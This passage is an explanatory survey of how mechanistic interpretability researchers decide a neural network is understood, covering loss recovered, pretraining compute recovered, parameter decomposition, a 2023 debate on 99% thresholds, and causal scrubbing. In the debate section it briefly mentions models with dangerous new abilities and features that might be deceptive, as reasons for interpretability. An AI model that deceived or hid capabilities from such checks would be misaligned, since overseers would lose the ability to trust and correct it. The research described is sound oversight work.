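# Criteria for declaring a neural network's internals well understood

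## Networks, explanations and the need for a stopping point

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A training procedure changes those numbers a little at a time until the function does well at some task, such as labelling photographs or continuing a piece of text. ChatGPT and Claude run on such networks. Their developers choose the task, the data and the training procedure, but nobody writes down the method the finished network uses. Anthropic acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how its models do most of the things they do. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover the method from the finished network. Its researchers have explained some small networks and some parts of large ones, and they disagree about what would count as a finished explanation.

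### What there is to look at

A network's adjustable numbers are its *weights*, which stay fixed once training ends. Running the network on an input produces *activations*, the intermediate results of the calculation, which vary with the input. The calculation proceeds in stages called *layers*. A typical layer multiplies the incoming activations by its weights, applies a simple nonlinear rule (replacing every negative number with zero, for instance) and passes the result on. A single entry in a layer's activations is a *neuron*.

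A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its basic task is next-token prediction, which means using the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" after "The capital of France is". The *loss* on a prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, about 0.7 if it was 1/2, and about 4.6 if it was 1/100. Training lowers the average loss over a very large amount of text.

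Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token position, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ encodes the tokens themselves and the other terms are whatever the layers have added so far. $\text{Attn}_k$ is the combined output of the layer's *attention heads*. Each head computes, for every position, how strongly to draw on each earlier position, and then copies over a mixture of the information there. $\text{MLP}_k$ comes from a block that handles each position separately and often retrieves facts. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can (to a good approximation) split the stream into the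 shares due to individual heads and layers.

Researchers can record every activation in a neural network, alter any weight and repeat a run exactly. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) noted how odd it is that one can know an artificial network's full wiring, the activity of every neuron and the whole training history, and still have to ask what it would mean to understand the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, locate the gap using three levels distinguished by the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system computes and why, what algorithm it uses, and how the hardware carries out that algorithm. People know essentially everything about a neural network at the hardware level, where there are only matrix multiplications, but they don't know the algorithm.

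Researchers trained a small transformer to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. They could inspect every weight. Yet *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recounts that they understood only in retrospect that the network had learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. The difficulty of explaining even this small network makes it easier to see why *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) names complexity, not opacity, as the central obstacle to studying deep learning as a whole.

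### Taking a network apart

Researchers want to produce an *explanation*, meaning an account of how all or part of a network computes its outputs, stated precisely enough to test. They have a few standard tools for building one.

The oldest method is *ablation*, which means replacing an internal signal with zero, its average, or its value on some other input, and observing what changes. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of running a model on "the capital of France is" while swapping in activations from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the swapped signal carries the difference between the two prompts. The swap can't detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer must be a city.

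A subtler weakness of ablation is that it can show a behaviour depends on a component without showing what the component does, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They compare the problem with experiments on zebra finches, in which silencing a certain brain region stops the bird's song at once but permanently damaging the same region causes only a temporary deficit. Similarly, when a researcher ablates an attention head in a language model, later components can partly make up for the loss, so the measured effect combines the head's own contribution with the response of everything downstream.

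A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to some explanation, carries out one behaviour. The usual example is the induction circuit, which needs two attention heads. The first marks each token with the identity of the token before it. The second, in a later layer, finds an earlier position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token at that position. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and "Ada" appears again, the circuit raises the probability of "Lovelace".

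Heads and neurons are convenient parts to study because they are built into the architecture, but they may be the wrong ones. Barez and colleagues describe an ideal neuron that is active on the word "blue", is near zero otherwise, and pushes the model's output towards blue things when a researcher turns it up. Many real neurons instead respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are directions in the space of activations (particular combinations of many neurons) that correspond to a recognisable property of the input. Networks may represent far more features than they have neurons by giving them directions that are almost at right angles, a popular idea that Barez and colleagues still treat as a hypothesis.

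The usual tool for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small auxiliary network trained to rebuild a layer's activations accurately from a few features in a very large dictionary. It might turn the thousands of numbers that a model holds at the word "Paris" into a short list such as "capital city, strongly; France, strongly; travel writing, faintly". The list depends on the autoencoder's training data. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat conversations had one.

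A *transcoder* is built like a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to reproduce a layer's output from the layer's input, again using a few active features. Where a sparse autoencoder might show that "France" and "question about a capital" are active at some point, a transcoder is meant to show the step in which those two features together produce "Paris". This bears on Sharkey and colleagues' complaint that autoencoders describe activations but not the mechanism itself.

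### Two programs that sort a list

When someone with an explanation of a network says the network is understood, they might mean that the explanation gives the same outputs as the network, that it goes through the same steps, or that a person can use it, for instance to predict what the network will do. An explanation can meet some of these criteria and not others, and this is also true of explanations of other systems.

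Two programs can sort the list 5, 2, 8, 1 in different ways. The picking program finds the smallest number, sets it aside as the next item of the answer, and repeats with what remains. The merging program sorts the pairs (5, 2) and (8, 1) separately, then merges the two sorted pairs. Both print 1, 2, 5, 8, and they agree on every other list too. If a machine is running the picking program and someone explains it as merging, comparing outputs will never show the mistake. Inspecting the machine halfway through will, because merging would have produced two sorted pairs, (2, 5) and (1, 8), while the machine holds a finished 1, 2 and an untouched 5, 8.

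Confusing merge sort with selection sort is harmless to someone who only wants to predict the sorted list. But for a million items, merge sort takes about 20 million comparisons and selection sort about 500 billion, so someone planning a sort that large needs to know which one is used. An explanation that matches both a network's outputs and its steps may still not be useful. A complete printout of the network's weights reproduces both exactly, but someone who has it understands the network no better than before.

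*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) examines two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, trained mostly on lists of 16 distinct integers and tested on lists of every possible length. The models learn two ways of sorting, only one of which works across lengths. Testing such a model only on lists of 16 would reveal little about which algorithm it relied on, and the difference matters for longer lists.

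He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to track whether the count of ones so far is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers counted a group of units as carrying the answer if transplanting its activations from another input made the output follow that other input more than 90% of the time. The smallest such group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They also constructed a pair of networks, one with internal feedback loops and one without, whose outputs have the same probabilities at the moment of response. Setting the input and reading that output cannot distinguish the two networks, however many trials are run, but recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is after about 17 trials.

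*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) borrows two older terms from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also share an algorithm and a functional architecture. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw nearly the same distinction for explanations. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if its outputs agree with the model's. It is explanatorily faithful, over some range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it gives at each layer closely match the model's activations.

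Their definition assumes that there is one right account of the process to match, and they argue that there is. In practice it can be hard to tell who has found it. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) begins with two teams that analysed the same algorithmic task and reached apparently valid but contradictory explanations of the same model. If the right account is unique, at least one team was wrong, and the checks that both explanations had passed did not reveal which.

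### What the field says it is after

The most widely shared statement of the field's goal comes from Sharkey and colleagues, 29 researchers from companies, universities and non-profit groups. They define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling the network more precisely or designing a better one. This definition makes usefulness the test of understanding and treats knowledge of the process as a means. It does not settle which kind of match is required, because it can be read as very strict or very loose. Perhaps no large model will ever be predictable on arbitrary inputs, but the word "or" means that achieving one practical goal with some knowledge of one mechanism is enough.

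Ayonrinde and Jaburi come at it from the other side and list what an explanation must be like to count as mechanistic at all. They set four requirements:

- It must be *model-level*, about the network itself and not the software around it that samples words or calls tools.
- It must be *ontic*, meaning that the things it mentions really exist in the network and are not convenient fictions.
- It must be *causal-mechanistic*, tracing an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect.
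- It must be *falsifiable*.

These are minimum conditions, and a correct account of one attention head could meet all four while the rest of the network remained unexplained. *Evaluating Explanations* adds virtues for choosing between rival accounts, such as accuracy, simplicity and success on data that nobody had when the explanation was made. It defines one of these virtues with a formula. An explanation $E$ is "hard to vary" if it sits at a local peak of $\log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$, its log accuracy minus its complexity, so that no small change improves it. These virtues help someone decide which of two explanations is better, but not whether the better one is good enough.

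Simon and colleagues, writing from the neighbouring field of deep learning theory in April 2026, note that interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". They say many of these researchers do share the working assumptions that activations encode the variables of a computation, that layers combine those variables in circuits, and that the circuits implement algorithms that allow "some level" of human-understandable description. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, also find no precise notion of a valid interpretation. They instead test whether two models share an interpretation without having to state it, so their method does not supply the interpretation itself. Researchers also disagree on the larger questions of whether complete understanding is worth pursuing and whether large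 networks allow it at all.

### Criteria and endpoints

In *Dmitry's Koan*, Vaintrob (2025) gives a stock objection to conference speakers who say they have interpreted a network: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that one also needs a metric that defines precision.

A *criterion* is a way of scoring an explanation, such as the share of outputs it gets right. An *endpoint* is a criterion together with the score at which people declare the network understood, such as 99% of outputs right. The *lag* is the time between a model's release and the date it reaches an endpoint. In the earlier example, a person explains a machine that sorts by picking as one that sorts by merging. That explanation reaches an endpoint of 99% agreement on outputs within a few hours, but it never reaches an endpoint of 99% agreement on the halfway state,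 so the lag there is infinite.

Changing the required score can change the result even when the criterion stays the same. He and colleagues studied five language models that share the design of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and differ only in the random seed used in training. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Each model needed two attention heads to carry the answer, but some needed three when the required success rate was set at 95%. In one model, the number needed at that threshold rose from two to three and fell back to two during the second half of training, while the model's accuracy hardly changed.

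Ayonrinde and Jaburi doubt that any neutral choice of precision exists, because the right one depends on how the explanation will be used. A rough explanation may be enough for someone who wants to monitor a model or nudge its behaviour, but someone who has to guarantee how a safety-critical system will behave needs a much finer one, and could reasonably say the same network is not yet understood.

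## How much of the model's loss an explanation recovers

Training lowers a language model's loss on text, so one natural way to score an explanation is by how much of that reduction it reproduces. Researchers put the explanation where the model, or a piece of the model, used to be, run the result on text held back from training, and compare the losses. The score is the *loss recovered*:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{explanation}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

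Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the original model, $L_{\text{explanation}}$ is the loss when the explanation is used in its place, and $L_{\text{baseline}}$ is the loss of a baseline with little or no information. The score is 100% when the explanation does as well as the model and 0% when it does no better than the baseline.

An explanation must be something a computer can run before it can replace part of a model. "This attention head copies names" doesn't qualify until someone writes a program that produces what the sentence predicts. A sparse autoencoder can already be run. Researchers replace one layer's activations at each token with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and the later layers compute from that reconstruction. A high score on this test therefore concerns only that layer's activations, because the other layers still do their usual computation, which the autoencoder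 doesn't explain.

### Ways of knowing nothing

The crudest baseline is a uniform guess, which gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, its loss is $\ln 50{,}277 \approx 10.83$. A guess based on word frequencies gives "the" a high probability and "Lovelace" a tiny one regardless of context, and its loss is much lower. Researchers can also get a baseline by replacing a signal in the model with its average (*mean ablation*) or with zero (*zero ablation*). *Aligned Training* (2026), a paper on improving sparse autoencoders, uses the loss under zero ablation.

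Goodfire, an interpretability company, published a good test case in May 2026. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters (another word for weights) and then split its weights into thousands of simple pieces. The model's loss on held-out text is 2.71. When each piece runs only to the extent that it matters for the token at hand, the loss is 2.99. Against a uniform guess the score is

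$$\frac{10.83 - 2.99}{10.83 - 2.71} = \frac{7.84}{8.12} \approx 96.5\%$$

The same explanation scores lower against a stronger baseline. Suppose that predicting from word frequencies alone would give a loss of 7.5 on this text, and predicting each token from the one before it would give 5.5. The decomposition would then score about 94% against the first baseline and 90% against the second.

The choice of baseline matters even more when the explanation covers only one part of the model. Suppose a model's loss is 3.00, rises to 3.02 when researchers mean-ablate one attention head, and is 3.01 when they replace that head with a program written from their explanation. The explanation recovers 50% of the head's contribution. Measured against a uniform guess, it scores 99.9%, but replacing the head with nearly anything would score about as high.

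### Training compute as the scale

OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) criticizes zero ablation as a baseline because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that even a very poor explanation looks good by comparison. When reconstructions from a 16-million-feature autoencoder trained on GPT-4's activations were substituted into the model at one layer, they recovered 98.2% of the loss against this baseline.

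In "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders", the preferred measure is *pretraining compute recovered*, the share of the original model's training compute needed to train a model to the loss that the explanation achieves. Replacing one layer's activations in GPT-4 with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them raised the loss to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The two numbers can differ so much because loss falls steeply early in training and very slowly afterwards. Models learn common words, grammar and stock phrases first, and these account for most of the drop. Nearly all of the difference between a strong model and a weak one comes from the last few per cent of the drop.

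Goodfire's model shows the same pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the model had first reached the decomposition's loss of 2.99 around step 9,400 of 100,000, or 9.4% of the way through training. The 96.5% and 9.4% figures describe the same gap of 0.28. The decomposition raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.99, which lowers the typical (geometric mean) probability on the correct next token from 6.7% to 5.0%, a drop of about a quarter.

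Even 9.4% is probably a little generous. Training makes large adjustments to the weights at first and gradually smaller ones, which lets the model settle into its lowest loss. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from a tenth of the way through a long run has not yet had the small adjustments, so a model whose training was planned to last only 9,400 steps would likely end up with a loss below 2.99. Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that comparisons between models depend on both developers having spent their compute about equally well.

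### Splitting a small model's weights

These figures come from *adversarial parameter decomposition*, which describes a network's weights, whereas sparse autoencoders describe its activations. The method's parts add up to the original network rather than imitating it.

1. **Split.** A layer's weights form matrices, or grids of numbers. The researchers write each of the model's 24 matrices as a sum of *subcomponents*, $W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$. Each subcomponent responds to one direction in the incoming activations, $V_c$, and adds one direction to the output, $U_c$. A leftover term holds whatever the sum misses, and training pushes it towards zero.
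2. **Rate.** A second network takes in the model's activations and gives every subcomponent, at every token, a *causal importance* $g$ between 0 and 1. A rating of 0 amounts to a claim that the subcomponent can go without affecting the output there. A rating of 1 means that it has to stay.
3. **Mask.** The researchers multiply each subcomponent by a mask $m = g + (1-g)\,r$, where $r$ lies between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with $g = 1$ always runs at full strength. One with $g = 0$ runs at any strength from nothing to full, depending on $r$.
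4. **Attack.** They choose $r$ at random, and separately let an optimiser search for the values of $r$ that do the most damage. They measure damage by *KL divergence*, which has the same units as the loss and is zero when two models give identical probabilities.
5. **Adjust.** Over 400,000 steps, training changes the subcomponents and the rating network together. It keeps the damage small while pushing the importances down, so that few subcomponents matter at any one token.

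The researchers allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, and the finished decomposition uses about 10,000. On average 205 of them, or 2.1%, matter at a given token.

Without the attack in step 4, a decomposition that reveals nothing about how the network works could pass. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one that invents a component for every training text, built to reproduce the model's output on that text and rated important only there. When only the important component runs, the output matches the model's on every text, but the components are just a giant lookup table. The attack allows the components rated unimportant to switch on in any combination. Thousands of the invented components then interfere with one another, and the output no longer matches. Components that are real parts of the network would pass, because those that explain the model on one text could run together with those that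 explain it on another and still be right about both.

The researchers ran the finished decomposition under several masks, without the leftover term. The third column below shows each loss as a share recovered, with a uniform guess as the baseline.

| Which subcomponents run | Loss | Loss recovered (uniform baseline) | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
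| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Important ones, plus the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 98.4% | 26.9% |
| Every one with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 97.2% | 11.8% |
| Every one with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 97.0% | 11.3% |
| Each one scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 96.5% | 9.4% |
| Every one with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8.0% |

With all of them at full strength, the subcomponents add up to the original weights apart from the small leftover, so the 82.4% is about as informative as the printout of the weights in the previous section. It does show how sensitive the compute scale is near the top, where a loss difference of 0.01 corresponds to almost a fifth of the training compute. The random-strength row also leaves much of the original network active, since a subcomponent rated unimportant still runs at half strength on average. Only the last four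 rows test the claim that a small set of parts accounts for the network's computation at each token, and there the decomposition recovers between 8% and 12% of the compute.

### How a good reconstruction score can mislead

Those last four rows are also the easiest to inflate. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that they could have made the reconstruction almost perfect for the importance-scaled mask, or the one that keeps everything above zero, by adding those masks to the training objective. The rating network would then have learned to pick combinations that happen to give the right output. They left the masks out and regard the attacked version as the most important figure because it is the hardest to inflate.

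By that figure, the decomposition holds up only briefly. The researchers used an optimiser to search for damaging strengths for the unimportant subcomponents, with one shared setting for a whole batch of 128 texts. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A uniform guess can diverge by at most 10.83 from any model with this vocabulary, so by 160 steps the network was doing far worse than random guessing, even though every subcomponent it supposedly needed was still running at the strength its rating required.

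Bushnaq and colleagues would like a decomposition to survive longer searches for ablations that break it, but they argue that requiring it to survive every search would be too strict. A network may hold many circuits that are idle on a given text and each add a little noise, which normally cancels out. An optimiser that can choose freely which circuits to ablate can remove the idle ones whose noise is negative and keep those whose noise is positive. The remaining noise then adds up and can break a decomposition that most people would call correct. They have no fully satisfying rule for how much robustness to require, but they suggest that it should cover the ablations researchers will actually want to perform when they study or edit the model.

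The rating network is a further worry. Going by the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list, it has roughly 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain, and it reads the whole passage, including tokens after the one it is rating. The subcomponents are simple, but a large network that nobody has explained determines which of them matter at a given token.

Transcoders can also reach a low loss in a way that has little to do with the original mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders to replace all four of the model's MLP blocks and match its final output. Some were trained on clean inputs, meaning that each transcoder received the activations of the untouched model. These added as little as 0.18 to the loss when tested on clean inputs, but between 2.9 and 3.5 when each received the slightly wrong output of the transcoders before it. Transcoders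 trained on the slightly wrong inputs did well on those (an increase of 0.32 at best) and badly on clean ones. They had learned to correct for each other's errors, which the original blocks don't do. The parameter decomposition added between 0.32 and 0.42 however the researchers ran it. The best transcoders had a lower loss than the decomposition when tested on the kind of input they were trained on, so ranking the methods by that loss would have put the less faithful replacement first.

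*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes *reconstruction*, how closely a substitute imitates one layer's output, from *replacement*, how closely the whole model behaves like the original with the substitutes in place. In that study, transcoders imitated individual layers about as well as some sparse selections of the layers' own neurons did, but using transcoders as the substitutes changed the model's final output substantially more.

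These scores also don't measure whether anyone understands the parts. Bushnaq and colleagues say their account of the 67-million-parameter model is incomplete. They can trace which subcomponents influenced which others on a particular prompt, and they rewrote one by hand to change the emoticons that the model produces, but they can't yet compute the model's output from their description without running the model. The OpenAI researchers worked on the same problem for GPT-2 small. They summarised when each autoencoder feature is active as a set of short token patterns with wildcards, replaced the real feature values with the values those patterns predicted, and measured the loss again. The result was better than an account of the model based on word pairs alone. This kind of score counts only what someone has written down, so it sets a much harder standard than a score for the autoencoder.

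### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Pretraining compute recovered is not widely used as a measure. Bushnaq and colleagues knew of only one earlier result to compare theirs with, OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder, which *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) also cites as its example of how much reconstructions degrade a model's performance. Their 8% to 27% covers every layer of a tiny model, while OpenAI's 10% covers one layer of a very large one, so we can't infer from these figures how either method would do on the other's problem.

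Most recent work reports loss recovered or the plain increase in loss. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders for Google's Gemma-2-2B recovered between 98.2% and 99.7% of the loss. One kind recovered 99.5% with a hundredth of the usual training data and 99.7% with all of it, though the paper's subtitle includes the caveat that equal performance does not guarantee the same features. The autoencoders of that kind that recovered 99.5% or more had about 1,700 to 2,000 features active at a time. This is hardly a shorter description than Gemma-2-2B's activations, which are only 2,304 numbers at one point.

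*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) replaced all of GPT-2 small with a version that has far fewer active weights. This version's loss was 3.90, which fell to 3.44 after the researchers trained the remaining weights further. This is an efficient way to get a sparse model, since training one from scratch to a loss of 3.45 took more than a hundred times as much text. But the lower loss is weaker evidence about GPT-2 small, because further training makes the replacement more of a new model.

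*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how much the loss of nine models rises when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces one layer's activations. The loss rose by 0.089 from 2.725 in Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.080 from 2.884 in Gemma-2-9B. If a uniform guess counts as recovering 0% of the loss, the reconstruction recovers about 99% in Llama. Qwen-2.5-7B's loss rose by 0.115, but by only 0.065 when the researchers routed the strongest single direction in its activations around the autoencoder and restored it afterwards, so a large part of the increase came from the autoencoder handling that direction badly.

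Four of the nine models are Pythia models, which differ in size but share a design and a training set. The researchers tested all four on the same text, which makes it possible to check how informative a score is.

| Model | Loss on the same text | Share of Pythia-6.9B's loss reduction (uniform baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 80% |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 87% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 97.2% |
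| Pythia-6.9B with one layer replaced | 3.205 | 97.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 100% |

Replacing a single layer of Pythia-6.9B made it slightly worse than an intact model one fifth its size. An explanation of Pythia-6.9B that scored 80% would predict text no better than a model with a hundredth of its parameters.

### Is 99% enough?

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* records a December 2023 debate about this problem. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, debated Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind.

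Nanda offered what he thought was the best existing explanation of a model component over all kinds of text. It concerned an attention head in GPT-2 small that does *copy suppression*, lowering the probability of repeating a word that earlier layers are about to repeat without good reason. His students had recovered 77% of the loss that the head accounts for by restricting it to that job, and 30% to 40% with a more specific account of how it does it. (The participants guessed that the textbook story about induction heads would get only 10% to 20%, and causal scrubbing, the subject of the next section, is where that estimate came from.)

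The sceptics thought 30% to 40% fell far short of a complete explanation, and they also objected to the measure. GPT-2 small already gets most of the way from mean ablation to GPT-4's loss, so an explanation could account for a large share of GPT-4's performance without covering anything that GPT-4 can do and GPT-2 small can't. Greenblatt proposed finding how much training compute would produce a model with the same loss as the explanation, an approach OpenAI's researchers took the following year. By his rough arithmetic, an explanation that recovered less than 98% of GPT-4's improvement over guessing from word frequencies or word pairs would perform like GPT-3.5. He put the threshold for large models at about 99%.

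People want to understand a new model because it might do something dangerous that earlier models could not. If researchers explain it just well enough to match an earlier model's loss, they may have explained only the abilities the two models share and missed any new, worrying ones. To be sure of covering those, they need a higher score than the earlier model would get. Greenblatt allowed that an explanation might include some of GPT-4's special abilities anyway, but argued that nobody could tell from the score.

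The Pythia figures support his claim, at least for small models. On that text, an explanation of Pythia-6.9B has to score 97.2%, measured from a uniform guess, just to match Pythia-1.4B. A harder baseline would lower both that number and every explanation's score, so 99% is not a fixed threshold. With any baseline, the threshold can be set by computing the score of the strongest model that people already consider safe or understood, and requiring more.

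Nanda called the point compelling but gave several reasons not to accept the threshold. He argued that much of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 gets the answer right and GPT-3.5 gets it wrong, and very little comes from GPT-4 being 1% better everywhere. If so, an average over all text is a poor way to find the difference, and researchers would learn more by studying the tasks on which GPT-4 does better. He also thought that explaining an important part of a behaviour, or its gist, might be useful enough.

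Greenblatt and Shlegeris were willing to count success on such tasks. If GPT-4 solved 50% of a set of programming problems and GPT-3.5 solved 20%, an explanation that reached 40% would impress them. They expected reaching 40% to be as hard as reaching 98% on ordinary text, because solving a programming problem uses so much of the model.

Nanda's second reply was that 99% may be out of reach for reasons unrelated to understanding. He expects a model to be a big stack of boring heuristics that interact in complicated ways, so every ablation disturbs something. Replacing a head with its average changes the size of the signal that later layers receive, and may also remove a head that was cancelling the output of others. The ablation itself would then cause part of the missing loss. One of the sceptics answered that he saw no reason to blame the ablation when the explanation might just be wrong,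 though he was happy in principle for researchers to test this by retraining the rest of the model around an explanation.

Karvonen (2025) ran something close to that test in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*. He took autoencoders trained only to rebuild activations and briefly trained them further on the model's final output, which removed 20% to 50% of the gap in loss. Small trainable adapters gave similar gains, but the gains did not add up when the methods were combined, which suggests a shared and easily corrected source of error. So Nanda was probably right that some of the gap comes from clumsy reconstruction. But at least half of the gap remained, and the autoencoders improved on some other measures of quality and got worse on others. The transcoders in Goodfire's study also show that training on the final output can teach a replacement to compensate for errors instead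 of computing what the original computes.

The two sides were close to agreeing on one use of interpretability. Some researchers hope to list every feature in a model to show that none is deceptive. Nanda was pessimistic about this and thought it would need something like 99.9%. The disagreement over 99% was mostly about whether anything short of a guarantee is worth having, and the participants did not settle it.

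### Interpretation at a stated precision

In January 2025, Dmitry Vaintrob took up the same problem in *Dmitry's Koan*. People can interpret a network only at some scale of precision, so he asked how to choose and state that scale.

He considers a very coarse explanation of a language model in the Llama family with 80 billion parameters. The explanation is an *n-gram* model, a table of which words tend to follow which sequences of two or three others. It needs no neural network and runs on a personal computer, yet it recovers most of the reduction in loss that Llama achieves over an untrained transformer. If recovering most of the loss were enough, Llama would count as well understood. But even GPT-1, or a much smaller transformer, predicts text better than the table does.

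Requiring an explanation to recover all of the model's loss is also a poor criterion. Some of what a trained network does is an accident of its training data or random initialisation. Vaintrob points to experiments and theory suggesting that networks use only a fraction of their weights for general skills and can use the rest to memorise individual examples. Each memorised example lowers the loss a little, so an explanation that recovered all of the loss would have to include every one. He also argues that there is no sharp boundary between memorising and understanding. For example, if fans have posted a line from an obscure novel a few dozen times, a circuit that stores the line will help the model predict new text as well as old, but hardly anyone would want that circuit in an explanation of the model. A sensible threshold lies somewhere between the loss an n-gram table recovers and all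 of it.

To state how far an explanation gets, Vaintrob proposes building a series of progressively worse versions of the model, $M_c$, ranging from $c = 0$, which guesses at random, to $c = 1$, the model under study. Researchers measure the loss of each version. If an explanation of $M_1$ achieves loss $L$, they find the version with the same loss and describe the explanation as good to that level. They can also run their experiment on the degraded version to see whether a finding that is messy in the full model holds more cleanly without the small effects.

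Training checkpoints are the obvious series, and pretraining compute recovered is this scale with $c$ as the fraction of training completed. On it, Goodfire's importance-scaled decomposition is an interpretation of the 67-million-parameter model at $c = 0.094$. Vaintrob mentions checkpoints as one option but doubts they are the best. An explanation and a checkpoint can have equal losses but be wrong about different words. Early in training, a network often picks up narrow tricks and only later replaces them with general methods, so a checkpoint with the right loss may lack the skills that an explanation ought to cover first.

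He would rather start from the finished model and move its weights a short distance at random, using a procedure that mixes training steps with noise (*Langevin sampling*) until the loss has risen to the chosen level. In theory this removes memorised details first, because they take up a lot of the weights relative to what they contribute, and the most general abilities last. He estimates that it would take an amount of compute somewhere between fine-tuning the model and training it again. He is less sure that loss is the right thing to hold fixed, since some models can easily lower theirs just by giving more probability to their top choices, which would move them along the scale without any change in their knowledge.

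## Causal scrubbing: replacing what the explanation says does not matter

Researchers measure loss recovered by running a replacement in the network's place, but Goodfire's work on transcoders showed that a replacement can reach a low loss by computing something the network doesn't. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposed a test that uses the network's own activations instead. Any explanation implies that some activations are interchangeable. If an attention head only checks whether a number is above 3, its activation on an input containing 8 should work just as well on an input containing 5. The test makes as many of these exchanges as possible at once and checks whether the network still performs its task.

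### The algorithm

Redwood's researchers express an explanation as two graphs and a correspondence between them. One graph is the network, divided into nodes such as the outputs of single attention heads. The other is a much smaller graph of computations that a person can follow. The correspondence matches each node of the small graph with a node of the network, and any unmatched network node counts as unimportant. The researchers also pick a behaviour to explain, usually the network's average loss on some dataset.

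The test works backwards from the output:

1. Draw a reference input at random from the dataset and start at the network's output node.
2. Look at every node that feeds into the current one. If a node has a partner in the small graph, work out the partner's value on the reference input. Then draw another input at random from all those that give the partner the same value.
3. Move to that node, treat the newly drawn input as its reference, and repeat step 2. Continue until the recursion reaches the network's input.
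4. If a node has no partner, use its activation on a random input. All the unimportant nodes that feed the same node share one random input.
5. Compute the network's output from this patchwork of activations, and score it against the correct answer for the first reference input.

Researchers repeat this for many reference inputs and convert the average loss into a share of loss recovered. The procedure can be slow because it visits each node once for every path from that node to the output, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the small graph.

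Step 4 could have used zero or an average instead of an activation from another input. The appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* argues against both, using a hypothetical network of three modules. The network normally relies on the first two, but in training it learned to use the third whenever the second is inactive. If researchers zero the second module, the network switches to the third, and the second looks useless. Replacing the second module's activation with one from another input makes the network use the wrong information, which reveals that it depends on that module. The replacement has all the usual properties of the module's activations except a connection to the current input, and calling a module unimportant means claiming that this connection doesn't matter.

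### One pass by hand

Redwood's toy example is a network that reads three digits and answers whether either of the first two is above 3. Three internal parts, A, B and C, feed a final part, D. In Redwood's explanation, A checks whether the first digit is above 3, B does the same for the second, and D answers yes if either check succeeds. The third digit and C don't matter, according to this explanation.

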